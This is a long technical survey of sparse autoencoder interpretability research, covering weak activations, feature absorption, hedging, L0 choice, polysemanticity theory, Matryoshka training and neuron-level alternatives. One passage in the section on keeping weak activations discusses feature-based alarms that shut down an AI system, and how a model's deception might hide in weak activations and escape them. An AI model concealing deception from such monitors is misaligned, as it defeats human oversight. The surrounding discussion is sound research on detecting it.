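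Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a blind comparison of Gated, Top-K and ordinary features that left out the weakest activations, because Gated and Top-K features look so different from ordinary ones in that range that raters could have told them apart. Two researchers scored 100 features and found no discernible difference between the types. They also thought it unclear whether consistency at low activations is an important measure for these features. In a separate automated test, Gated and Top-K features scored as well as ordinary features from autoencoders with much larger reconstruction error, but the researchers suggest the task may have been easier for the Gated and Top-K features because they have fewer weak activations to predict.

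Some features are hard to interpret even after weak activations are removed. JumpReLU and Top-K dictionaries tend to have more features that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated ones do, and *Jumping Ahead* found these features less interpretable than others. They made up fewer than 0.06% of features, or about 80 in a dictionary of 131,000. In one of Anthropic's Top-K runs, with $k$ set to 100, dozens of features fired this often and most seemed uninterpretable, even though their activations were strong enough to survive the cut-off.

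### What it costs to round weak activations to zero

Researchers can also apply a cut-off to a finished dictionary by rounding activations below a threshold to zero. In their 2024 paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, Templeton and colleagues say they don't expect very weak activations to be especially meaningful. They had observed that such a cut-off can improve specificity among weak activations without substantially increasing the reconstruction error, though they give no figure for the increase.

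We would expect a small increase whether or not the weak activations mean anything. In the earlier example of bridges and monuments, a threshold of 2 removes every monument but only 3% of the feature's total squared activation, so the reconstruction hardly changes. But the monuments were a coherent group, and a researcher might reasonably have called them a secondary meaning.

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) argues geometrically for a minimum activation threshold. A larger activation goes with a larger cosine between the input vector and the encoder direction, so a small activation probably means the feature has not detected anything. This argument works well for a token whose vector contains one main concept. But a residual stream vector usually combines many, and a concept that is present but contributes little to the vector's length will also have a small cosine. In the example, the faint A would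 fall below the threshold along with B.

Published measurements of how much reconstruction worsens with fewer activations are indirect. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) took trained dictionaries and replaced the Top-K rule with a fixed threshold, chosen to keep the average number of active features at 64. The largest change was a fall in explained variance from 0.8577 to 0.8511, so the unexplained part grew by about 5%. This shows that a global threshold can replace Top-K with little loss in reconstruction, but not how much is lost by having fewer activations, because the average number didn't change.

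The Gated paper suggests that pruning weak activations from ordinary dictionaries might close some of the performance gap, but does not report trying it. A related experiment suggests that such repairs have limits. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took an ordinary dictionary for a one-layer model, froze its directions and retrained only the scaling and offset of its activation strengths. This fixed the shrinkage but explained only a small part of the Gated dictionary's advantage. They conclude that the rest came from better encoder and decoder directions. A dictionary trained with a cut-off may therefore differ from an ordinary one in what its features represent as well as in how many weak activations it has.

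Reconstruction error is a limited guide to what information a cut-off removes. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, treats a good balance of sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient, since small improvements in that balance don't necessarily make a dictionary more useful. By the same reasoning, a small loss in reconstruction quality might matter a great deal for some tasks and not at all for others.

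A more direct test is to remove activations and see whether the model still gives the right answer. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, did this with Gemma 2 9B Instruct, using reading comprehension questions from SQuAD that the model already answered correctly. For each question, they ranked the active features by average activation over the whole input and set some of them to zero on every token. At most, they removed half as many features as were active on the last token. When they removed this many from the bottom of the ranking, 98.4% of the answers still matched exactly, compared with 53.4% when they removed the same number from the top.

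This is good evidence that a model can do without its least active features on this kind of task, but weaker evidence about the weak activations of features that also fire strongly. Removing the bottom group leaves in place the weak activations of features near the top of the ranking. It may also remove some strong activations, because a feature that fires strongly on just one token in a long passage has a low average. A proper test of the noise view would remove only the weak activations of every feature and keep the strong ones.

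The same experiment shows that activation strength is an imperfect measure of importance. Shu and colleagues also ranked features by estimated influence, which is a feature's activation multiplied by the sensitivity of the model's output to it. Removing the ten most active features left 91.8% of answers intact, while removing the ten most influential left 51.2% intact. Some features must therefore matter more than their average activation suggests. Templeton and colleagues found a similar mismatch in an example from Claude 3 Sonnet, where only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect.

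### The case for keeping weak activations

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, the LessWrong post that drew attention to the Golden Gate Bridge feature's median activation, also considers using a "code error" feature as an alarm that shuts down an AI system. At its normal threshold, the feature would give too many false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

In the comments, one reader argued that weak activations matter because of circuits, the groups of connected features that carry out a computation together. Suppose researchers find that a later feature combines the Golden Gate Bridge feature with a feature for positive sentiment. They would understand the later feature when the bridge feature fires strongly, but not when both inputs are weak, because nobody has worked out what the bridge feature's weak activations mean. The reader also suggested that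 a model might represent something like deception through weak activations of several features with other names, in which case an alarm that ignored weak activations would not detect it.

When Templeton and colleagues suppressed the code error feature, Claude 3 Sonnet predicted the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug. This is some evidence against the possibility that the model recorded the error mainly in weak activations of other features, because then suppressing one feature should not have been enough. But the researchers gave the feature a large negative value instead of merely setting it to zero, and this might have outweighed a weak signal from other features.

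The post's author agreed that circuits were a worry and suggested, as a compromise, pretending that a feature switches on only above about half its maximum activation. A reader of the model's activity would then see only that it was "strongly thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge". This may work for a rough summary of a text, but it doesn't answer the objection about circuits, because later layers still receive the activations that the summary hides. The author also asked how often any feature exceeds half its maximum on a given token. If that is rare, the summary will be blank for most of the text.

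Another commenter ran a small experiment to test whether a model needs its weaker activations. It used a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream and an attention head in the next layer that attended to the name "Mary" and not to "John". When the commenter rebuilt the activations from only the $k$ most active features, three features were enough for the head to attend to "Mary". When the commenter replaced "John" with "Martha", the head needed more features to attend to "Mary".

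The result makes sense if a few strong features encode that a token is a name, and perhaps a typically male or female one, while weaker features encode the details that distinguish Mary from Martha. The commenter predicted that weak activations would matter most when the model has to make fine distinctions like this. SQuAD questions may rarely require such distinctions, which could be why the model in Shu and colleagues' test did so well without its least active features.

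The test is very small, though. The commenter describes one attention head and one pair of substitutions, and doesn't say how many features "Martha" required. The procedure also ranks features by their activation on one token, so the fourth or fifth feature may still be firing close to its own maximum. A reconstruction from three features leaves out much of the original vector, so the extra features might have helped only by reducing the error.

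Evidence from whole dictionaries is similar. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the OpenAI paper that brought Top-K to language models, compared dictionaries with different numbers of active features. Allowing more active features made features harder to explain through simple patterns of tokens, but the dictionaries recovered known concepts better, and removing a single feature affected fewer of the model's predictions. According to Anthropic's review of the paper, recovery of known concepts was best at 64 to 128 active features in GPT-2, and the effects of removing a feature were narrowest at 128 to 256. A stricter cut-off can therefore give features that are easier to describe but less useful. However, the dictionaries were trained separately, so the weak activations themselves may not be responsible for the difference.

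There is also a theoretical reason to expect losses that reconstruction error barely registers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the vector for a piece of reasoning has two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The first part lies along a fixed direction $v_1$ and is the same in every example. The second part, $g$, varies between examples and spreads randomly over many other directions, all perpendicular to $v_1$ and to each other. The paper argues that sparse activation rules suppress $g$ because it is small along any single direction, even when it is large in total.

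Suppose $a$ is 1, $b$ is 0.2, and the varying part spreads over 400 directions. Its size along each direction is then typically about 0.01, far below the earlier threshold of 0.15. Rounding to zero removes all 400 values and leaves only the part that every example shares. The vectors lose less than 4% of their average squared length, but that includes everything that distinguished one piece of reasoning from another.

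## The view that training makes features mix concepts

On the noise view, a feature's direction is right and crowding produces its stray activations. Since 2024, several researchers have argued that the direction is often wrong. Training rewards a dictionary for rebuilding the language model's activity with few active features, and a feature that combines two concepts sometimes does this better than a feature for either one. If this is the cause, a secondary meaning may be coherent but reflect the dictionary rather than the language model.

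Testing the idea requires knowing which concepts a dictionary should find, and nobody knows this for a language model. Researchers therefore begin with toy models. They pick some directions as the true concepts, decide how often each concept occurs, and make each artificial activation vector by adding the directions of the concepts present in it. They then train a dictionary on these vectors and compare its features with the true concepts.

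### Absorption

Some concepts imply others. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. A dictionary with separate features for "short" and "starts with S" would normally activate both on that word. It can represent the word with one fewer active feature by adding the "starts with S" direction to the decoder direction of the "short" feature and leaving the general feature inactive. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this absorption because the specific feature takes over part of the general feature's role.

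Suppose both concepts have strength 1 and their directions have length 1 and lie at right angles. Two separate features then add 1 + 1 = 2 to the activity penalty (before multiplying by $\lambda$). A single feature for the combined direction adds only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, the length of the two directions' sum. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favours the combined feature.

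Chanin and colleagues' toy model had four concepts and a dictionary of four features. One concept was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. The researchers then made the second concept occur only alongside the first, still on 5% of inputs. The first feature kept the right decoder direction but no longer fired when the second concept was present, and the second feature's decoder direction became a sum of the two concepts' directions. The other two features stayed correct. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves more generally that hierarchies of concepts create solutions of this kind in which training can get stuck.

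Chanin and colleagues looked for evidence in a language model by studying spelling, where every token has a known right answer. They asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's vectors directly, for each letter. They then compared the probes with features from Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries from Google DeepMind. In one of these dictionaries, feature 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81 out of 1. This score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the feature's firings that fall on tokens starting with S) and sensitivity (the share of tokens starting with S on which it fires). But the feature does not fire on "short", a word the model can spell.

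Another feature, 1085, fires on "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens. The cosine between its decoder direction and the "starts with S" probe is 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Removing it changed the model's answer far more than removing any other feature. After the researchers took the "starts with S" component out of feature 1085, removing the rest had no significant effect.

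Neither feature's examples show a second meaning. All the examples for feature 1085 are forms of "short", and those for feature 6510 start with S. The second meaning of feature 1085 is in its decoder direction, so it appears only in the feature's effect on the model's output. Absorption therefore explains low sensitivity much better than it explains secondary responses.

Absorption can affect weak activations, though. Sometimes the general feature still fires alongside the specific one, but less strongly, which the benchmark SAEBench counts as partial absorption. A weak activation may then occur on an ordinary case of the feature's primary meaning. In that case, the weakness doesn't mean that the text is a marginal example or that the activation is noise.

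Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in dictionaries that were wider or had a lower L0. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and one specific feature matters much more than any other. The tests used a word's first letter, which is an unusually strict property, so the rates may differ for topics such as bridges.

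### Hedging

Absorption requires a dictionary with room for both features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied dictionaries with room for only one, and found that this feature mainly follows one concept but includes a fraction of another. They call this effect hedging.

Features mix concepts because training minimizes squared reconstruction error. Suppose concept A occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with concept B on another 10%, and B never occurs alone. A feature that points exactly along A misses B on 10% of inputs, so its average squared error is 0.10. If the feature tilts about 17 degrees towards B, it reconstructs A slightly less accurately but recovers part of B, and the error falls to about 0.07. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for these frequencies and found the minimum at a mixture of the two concepts, with or without an activity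 penalty.

They also trained a dictionary with a single feature on several versions of this problem. A short calculation predicts the results. Suppose the feature fires at strength 1 whenever A is present and never otherwise. The best constant vector $b$ is then the average input without A, and the best decoder direction is the difference that A makes to the average input:

$$d = v_A + \big[P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)\big]\, v_B$$

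Here $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the directions of concepts A and B, and $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability that B is present when A is. The table compares the term in brackets with what the trained feature contained.

| Relation between A and B | $P(B \mid A)$ | $P(B \mid \text{not } A)$ | Difference | B in the trained feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| B occurs only with A | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Positive, with about a quarter of A's cosine |
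| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Positive, unless the activity penalty is high |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative |

In the independent case, the constant vector absorbed B at strength 0.2, which is how often B occurs, and this kept B out of the feature. A high activity penalty prevented mixing only in the positively correlated case, because only there does mixing make the feature fire more often. With a second feature, the dictionary recovered both concepts exactly in the two correlated cases.

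If B sometimes occurs without A, the feature may fire weakly on B alone. B would then look like a secondary meaning, probably one related to A, because concepts that occur together are often related. Hedging could therefore produce the same examples as the related-cases view, such as a "bridges" feature that fires weakly on monuments, even if the model represents the two concepts separately.

If B occurs only with A, the feature fires more strongly when both are present and has no secondary responses to find. B then appears too often among the top examples, so the label may be too narrow. A negative component is even harder to notice because it only weakens the feature's response to A when B is also present.

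Nobody can list the true concepts in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging there indirectly. They added 64 new features to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old features had contained part of what the new ones represent, that part should move out of them. The researchers measured how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones, compared with a copy that had the same extra training but no new features, and subtracted the shift along random directions. They tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2b. Hedging was much greater at 4,096 features and below, but still above zero at the largest size.

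They also looked closely at one case, in which they added a single feature to a dictionary of 8,192. The new feature came to fire on links to stylesheets (CSS files) in the code of web pages. The existing feature that lost most of the new feature's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that appears mainly in such links but also in links to other files. We would expect hedging between features related in this way. The test shows that part of the CSS concept left the "rel" feature, but not whether anyone reading that feature's examples would have noticed a second meaning.

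### Too few active features

A dictionary with a feature for every concept can also mix them if too few features can fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this with five concepts, each present on 40% of inputs, so an average of two were present at a time. The first concept was positively correlated with the other four. A dictionary trained with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. The researchers then started another dictionary from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The features for the other four concepts each picked up a positive component of the first concept, but no component of one another. When the correlations were negative, they picked up a negative component of the first concept instead. The researchers suggest that a "French poetry" feature in a language model might acquire a negative component of "Harry Potter" this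 way.

A larger experiment had 50 concepts, with 11 present on average. The trained dictionary was correct at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 18, many features were still correct but others mixed concepts, and at 5, every feature was affected. The researchers also built the correct dictionary by hand and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained dictionary with mixed features. More or better training would not help, because the incorrect dictionary has the lower loss. A researcher who chose between the two by reconstruction error at the same L0 would also reject the correct one.

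Correcting the L0 during training may not fix the features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised it from 2 to 11, many features remained wrong, although lowering it from 20 to 11 led to a correct dictionary.

Someone reading such a feature's activating examples would probably find no single second meaning. Each feature contains small parts of many concepts that tend to accompany its main one, so its weak activations would be scattered across many subjects. In the examples alone, this would look much like interference between directions in the model. Retraining the dictionary with a higher L0 is one way to distinguish the two, since activations caused by the limit on active features should then become rarer.

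The evidence from language models is less direct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b over a wide range of L0 values and tested them on more than 100 classification tasks. Small groups of features classified best at an L0 of around 200. Well below that value, features that should have been inactive lined up much more with arbitrary inputs, as they did in the toy model when features mixed concepts. Most of the public dictionaries they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

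In the absorption study, however, the cleanest first-letter features in Gemma-2-2B came from dictionaries with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. Chanin and colleagues caution against treating these values as optimal because results differ between letters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the same L0 can be too high for some features in a dictionary and too low for others, in which case no single value would be best.

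### A theory of the trade-off

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, treat these effects as results of one trade-off. They take two quantities from information theory. The rate $R$ is the average number of active features, or L0, and the distortion $D$ is the average squared reconstruction error. To these they add a measure of polysemanticity, which compares the directions of a dictionary's $m$ features with the directions of the true concepts:

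$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_\ell c_{r\ell}^2\Big)$$

Here $c_{r\ell}$ is the cosine of the angle between feature $r$ and concept $\ell$. A feature that points along one concept adds 0 to the sum. A feature that combines two perpendicular concepts equally has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$ with each, so it adds ½. The measure does not depend on what the concepts are about, so a mixture of bridges and monuments scores the same as a mixture of Socrates and Los Angeles.

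Suppose we set limits on $D$ and $P$ and look for the dictionary with the lowest rate that meets both. Tightening the limit on $P$ rules out some dictionaries and adds none, so the lowest achievable rate rises or stays the same. The same holds for the lowest achievable distortion when the limit on the rate is fixed. This result needs no assumptions about the concepts, but it is weak because the argument would work for any other property in place of $P$, and because requiring monosemanticity may not increase the rate or distortion at all.

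To find out when there is a real cost, Mencattini and colleagues make some simplifying assumptions. The concepts are at right angles, each is either absent or present at strength 1, the autoencoder has no constant terms, and its features can add only whole concepts. An input is then just a set $S$ of concepts, and its reconstruction is another set $\hat S$. Concepts in both sets cancel when we subtract one vector from the other:

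$$x - \hat x = \sum_{\ell \in S \setminus \hat S} v_\ell \; - \sum_{\ell \in \hat S \setminus S} v_\ell$$

The first sum contains the concepts that the dictionary missed, and the second contains those it added wrongly. Because the remaining directions are perpendicular and have length one, Pythagoras' theorem gives a squared length of one for each of them. The distortion is therefore the average number of mismatched concepts:

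$$D = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|S| + |\hat S| - 2\,|S \cap \hat S|\,\big]$$

This example has three concepts, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and a dictionary with two features, which may both fire on the same input. The next table gives the probability of each combination of concepts and the number of mismatches for three possible dictionaries. The joint feature fires when $i$ and $j$ are both present and adds both.

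| Concepts present | Probability | Features for $j$ and $k$ | Features for $i$ and $j$ | Joint $i+j$ feature and one for $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $i$ | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $j$ | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $k$ | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $i, j$ | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $i, k$ | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $j, k$ | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $i, j, k$ | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Distortion** | | **0.28** | **0.15** | **0.14** |
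| **Rate** | | **0.43** | **0.56** | **0.36** |
| **Polysemanticity $P$** | | **0** | **0** | **0.25** |

Features for $j$ and $k$ miss $i$ every time it occurs, which gives a loss of 0.28. Replacing the $j$ feature with the joint one halves the loss to 0.14, although $P$ rises from 0 to 0.25. Subtracting one loss from the other shows when this replacement pays off in general:

$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}$$

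The left side is the probability that $i$ and $j$ occur together, and the right side is the probability that $j$ occurs without $i$. Training therefore favors the joint feature if $i$ is present on more than half of the inputs that contain $j$. Here $i$ is present on three-quarters of them.

Features for $j$ and $k$ are not the best monosemantic pair, so comparing the joint feature with them overstates its advantage. Features for $i$ and $j$ give a distortion of 0.15, which the joint feature lowers only to 0.14. Its larger advantage is a lower rate. In a monosemantic dictionary that never adds an absent concept, each firing removes exactly one mismatch, so $D + R$ equals the average number of concepts present, here 0.71. The joint dictionary lowers this total to 0.50 because one firing can rebuild two concepts. To match its distortion of 0.14, a monosemantic dictionary would need a third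 feature and a rate of at least 0.57.

The joint feature would be hard to recognise as a mixture. If $i$ were bridges and $j$ were rivers, every example would contain both, and a reader might reasonably label the feature "bridges over rivers". The mistake would show up as low sensitivity when someone used the feature to find bridges.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Mixing also occurs without the assumption that concepts are at right angles. That assumption is strange for this subject, since the case for sparse autoencoders began with the idea that models give concepts overlapping directions. Mencattini and colleagues simulated 20 concepts in six dimensions, where some overlap is unavoidable, and again found that stricter limits on $P$ led to a worse combination of rate and distortion.

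*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used a much larger and more realistic toy model, with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. The concepts had overlapping directions, varying strengths, correlations and hierarchies. None of the five types of autoencoder tested recovered the concepts perfectly. Stronger correlations improved the reconstructions but made the features slightly worse at detecting individual concepts, as we would expect if the features were mixing them. The exact inequalities may not hold under such conditions, but training still appears to favor mixing.

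Dropping the all-or-nothing rule increases the advantage of mixing in the three-concept example. A feature with a direction halfway between $i$ and $j$ can now fire at half strength when only one of them is present. It then adds half of each concept, which leaves a squared error of ½ instead of 1. The loss of the joint dictionary falls from 0.14 to 0.07, while the loss with separate features for $i$ and $j$ stays at 0.15. The joint feature also now has visible secondary responses, because it fires fully on text with both concepts and at half strength on text with only one.

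The narrow dictionary matters more. With a third feature, and two still able to fire at once, separate features for $i$, $j$ and $k$ have a loss of only 0.01, which comes from inputs where all three concepts occur. If only one feature can fire at a time, the same three features have a loss of 0.26, while a dictionary with features for $i+j$, $i$ and $k$ has a loss of 0.10. A wider dictionary therefore removes the incentive to mix concepts only if enough features can fire at once, which agrees with the experiments on L0.

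Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without increasing rate or distortion requires different training data, not a different architecture. This is true in the example, where the wider monosemantic dictionary has a rate of 0.70 instead of 0.36. But a higher rate may be worth accepting, and researchers can choose it without changing the data.

### Joint occurrence or correlation

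The two hedging accounts disagree about what causes mixing. *Feature Hedging* attributes it to correlation, meaning that one concept is more or less likely when the other is present. Mencattini and colleagues argue that correlation is at best a proxy and that mixing depends on how often the concepts occur together. They refer to a counterexample in their appendix, but the appendix gives only the inequalities, though a counterexample isn't hard to construct.

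Suppose $i$ and $j$ are independent and each is present on 90% of inputs, while $k$ is independent of both and present on 50%. A joint feature for $i$ and $j$ plus a feature for $k$ has a loss of 0.18, the probability that exactly one of $i$ and $j$ is present. The best monosemantic pair, $i$ and $j$, has a loss of 0.50. The joint feature therefore gives a lower loss even though $i$ and $j$ are uncorrelated. Now suppose $i$ and $j$ each occur on 1% of inputs and occur together on 0.4%. They occur together 40 times as often as they would if they were independent, and their correlation is about 0.39. But $i$ is present on only 40% of the inputs that contain $j$, so replacing the $j$ feature with a joint one would increase the loss.

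The first case is unlikely to matter much in practice. Two independent concepts meet the condition for a joint feature only if one of them is present on more than half of all inputs, and few concepts are that common. The theory also leaves out the constant vector $b$, which can rebuild very common concepts without using a feature. Removing $b$ from the single-feature calculation above replaces the difference in brackets with $P(B \mid A)$, so B would mix in even if it were independent of A. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from whether the model has a constant vector.

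The second case is more important because it shows that correlated concepts don't always merge completely. They can still mix partially, which the all-or-nothing rule excludes by assumption. For rare concepts, the two accounts are fairly consistent. Correlation makes a feature take on a small part of another concept, and concepts merge fully only when they occur together so often that they must also be strongly correlated.

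*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives a better argument for joint occurrence. It describes how a dictionary may learn a "red triangle" feature instead of separate features for "red" and "triangle", even when colour and shape are independent. The limit on activity favours this because a dictionary with enough features to cover the combinations can use one active feature per object instead of two. A reader would see a narrow but coherent concept, much as with the bridges over rivers.

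### Wider dictionaries and Matryoshka training

Making a dictionary wider reduces hedging but creates more opportunities for absorption. Bussmann and colleagues found an example of absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature fires on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fires on "Lily", because a new feature for that name fires instead.

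Matryoshka training, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, tries to keep both the general and the specific feature. It puts the features in a fixed order and requires the first group to rebuild the input without help from the rest. The first two groups together must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. With group boundaries at $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the main part of the loss is

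$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. If a "female words" feature in the first group stopped firing on "Lily", the first reconstruction would get worse, and a "Lily" feature in a later group could not make up for it.

On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared a Matryoshka dictionary of 65,536 features with a BatchTopK dictionary, a variant of Top-K that fixes the average number of active features. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate on the first-letter test was 0.05 for the Matryoshka dictionary and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka dictionary needed one feature per letter on average, compared with three for BatchTopK. However, it explained 70% of the variance rather than 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. On most of their tests, larger Matryoshka dictionaries did as well as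 or better than smaller ones, while other types often got worse with size.

However, the first group is itself a narrow dictionary, so it is subject to hedging. In a toy model with one general concept and three specific ones, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that too much weight on the first group's loss added parts of the specific concepts to the general feature. With no weight on that loss, the dictionary showed absorption. At a weight of 0.25, the two errors nearly cancelled. But when the specific concepts occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the inputs that contained the general one, no single weight worked for all three. In Gemma-2-2b, giving each group about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores, but not all, compared with equal weights.

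Matryoshka training thus appears to reduce mixing without eliminating it, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It is still uncertain how much the training reduces mixing in language models, partly because Mencattini and colleagues found that none of the usual benchmark scores clearly follows the trade-off their theory predicts.

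Toy models avoid that problem because the right answers are known. In *SynthSAEBench*, where the dictionaries had 4,096 features for 16,384 concepts, the Matryoshka type matched the concepts best despite its poor reconstructions. Its features detected them with an average F1 of about 0.88. Probes trained with the correct answers reached 0.974, so the vectors contained most of the information needed to separate the concepts. Language models may not contain equally definite concepts, which matters for proposals such as *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026).

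## The view that these features are the wrong units

Matryoshka training and a better choice of L0 are both meant to produce a dictionary with one feature for each of the model's concepts. Some researchers doubt that any dictionary can do this, because the model may not be built from such features. If so, retraining would change which meanings a feature combines but would never separate them all. Some of these critics would also study relations between features, while others would go back to studying the model's own neurons.

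### Features that break down into other features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether features form a canonical set, meaning a unique and complete set whose features cannot be broken into smaller ones. They compared eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, and two public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

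A procedure called stitching adds a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller dictionary was missing information. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had a similar feature, and the same information is now counted twice. In GPT-2, a feature usually improved the reconstruction if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete as well as coarse.

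Other features in the larger dictionaries were close to several features in a smaller one, as if each combined several of the smaller dictionary's features. To look for these parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It rebuilds each direction from a few "meta-features". For example, it rebuilt the direction of an "Einstein" feature from "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Many meta-features resembled features from smaller dictionaries, so a larger dictionary can be less atomic than a smaller one. The likely cause is the same pressure toward sparsity that produces "red triangle" features, since using one active feature is sparser than using three.

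A compound feature of this kind should have predictable secondary responses. Suppose the three parts have perpendicular directions of length one, and the feature's encoder direction is their sum, scaled to length one. If all three parts are present at strength 1, the input's dot product with the encoder direction is $3/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. With two parts it is about 1.15, and with one about 0.58. With a bias of −1, the feature fires at 0.73 on Einstein, at 0.15 on Marie Curie (a famous scientist) and on Beethoven (a famous German), and not at all on an unknown German village. Curie and Beethoven each share a different pair of parts with Einstein, although both look like cases related to him.

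A feature can have parts without being polysemantic, just as "bachelor" combines "unmarried" and "man" but is still one concept. A meta-SAE is also a sparse autoencoder, so the parts it finds may depend on its own size and activity limit. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Relations between features

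Claflin (2026) argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that a model's activity encodes how concepts combine as well as which ones are present. For example, "surprise" suggests joy alongside "birthday" and anxiety alongside "diagnosis". A neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" may therefore be computing something about the pair, such as "fashionable", rather than storing two unrelated concepts. An ordinary sparse autoencoder only adds features together, so on this view its features carry information about both the concepts present and how they combine.

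To test this, Claflin trained a dictionary of 50,000 features on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and added a component that corrects its reconstruction. In simplified form, the correction is

$$r = \sum_i f_i\, w_i + \sum_{i<j} f_i f_j\, (v_i \odot v_j)$$

where $w_i$ and $v_i$ are learned vectors and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The second sum has a term for every pair of features, which is zero unless both fire.

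Training the dictionary and the correction together reduced the reconstruction error from 0.275 for an ordinary autoencoder to 0.162. But most of the benefit came from the first sum, the linear part, which contains no relations. When Claflin replaced the model's activity with the reconstruction, the linear part alone reduced the distortion of the model's predictions by 50.9%, and both parts together by 51.9%. The linear part can also be folded into the decoder, because $f_i d_i + f_i w_i = f_i(d_i + w_i)$, so its success suggests that the original dictionary could have been better, not that it lacked a way to represent relations.

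The pairwise part does test the proposal. Claflin found a unit in that part that responded to combinations of formality and emotion, held it at several strengths, and measured the effect on four groups of words. Its effect on emotional words depended on whether they were formal or casual (p = 0.027), so the two properties were not simply additive. This is a single unit, which Claflin picked from 7,500 because it was the most sensitive to these combinations. None of these measurements shows whether features respond to fewer unrelated subjects once a model of their relations is available.

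### Cammarata's estimate for neurons

If learned features are unsatisfactory, the obvious alternative is the model's own neurons. The original objections to neurons were that they are polysemantic and that explanations need too many of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. Several studies in October and November 2026 then challenged the claim that neurons are polysemantic.

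In many newer models, a neuron multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Cammarata counts the two signs separately and calls each one a "neuron pole". Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles mainly do one job, though many of these also have minor responses to related things, which the essay calls offshoots. About 7% do two related jobs, and 2–4% are still unexplained.

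A neuron that fired positively on recipes and negatively on court reports would thus count as two clean poles, despite responding to two unrelated subjects. If clean poles were spread independently across neurons, a rate of 90% clean poles would mean that 81% of neurons had one main meaning on each side, and those neurons could still have two meanings in all. The pole is the fairer unit for comparison with sparse autoencoders, because a feature's activation is never negative.

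The estimate also depends on what counts as an offshoot. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some responses that seemed unrelated turned out to anticipate the word "boat". The labelling tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text.

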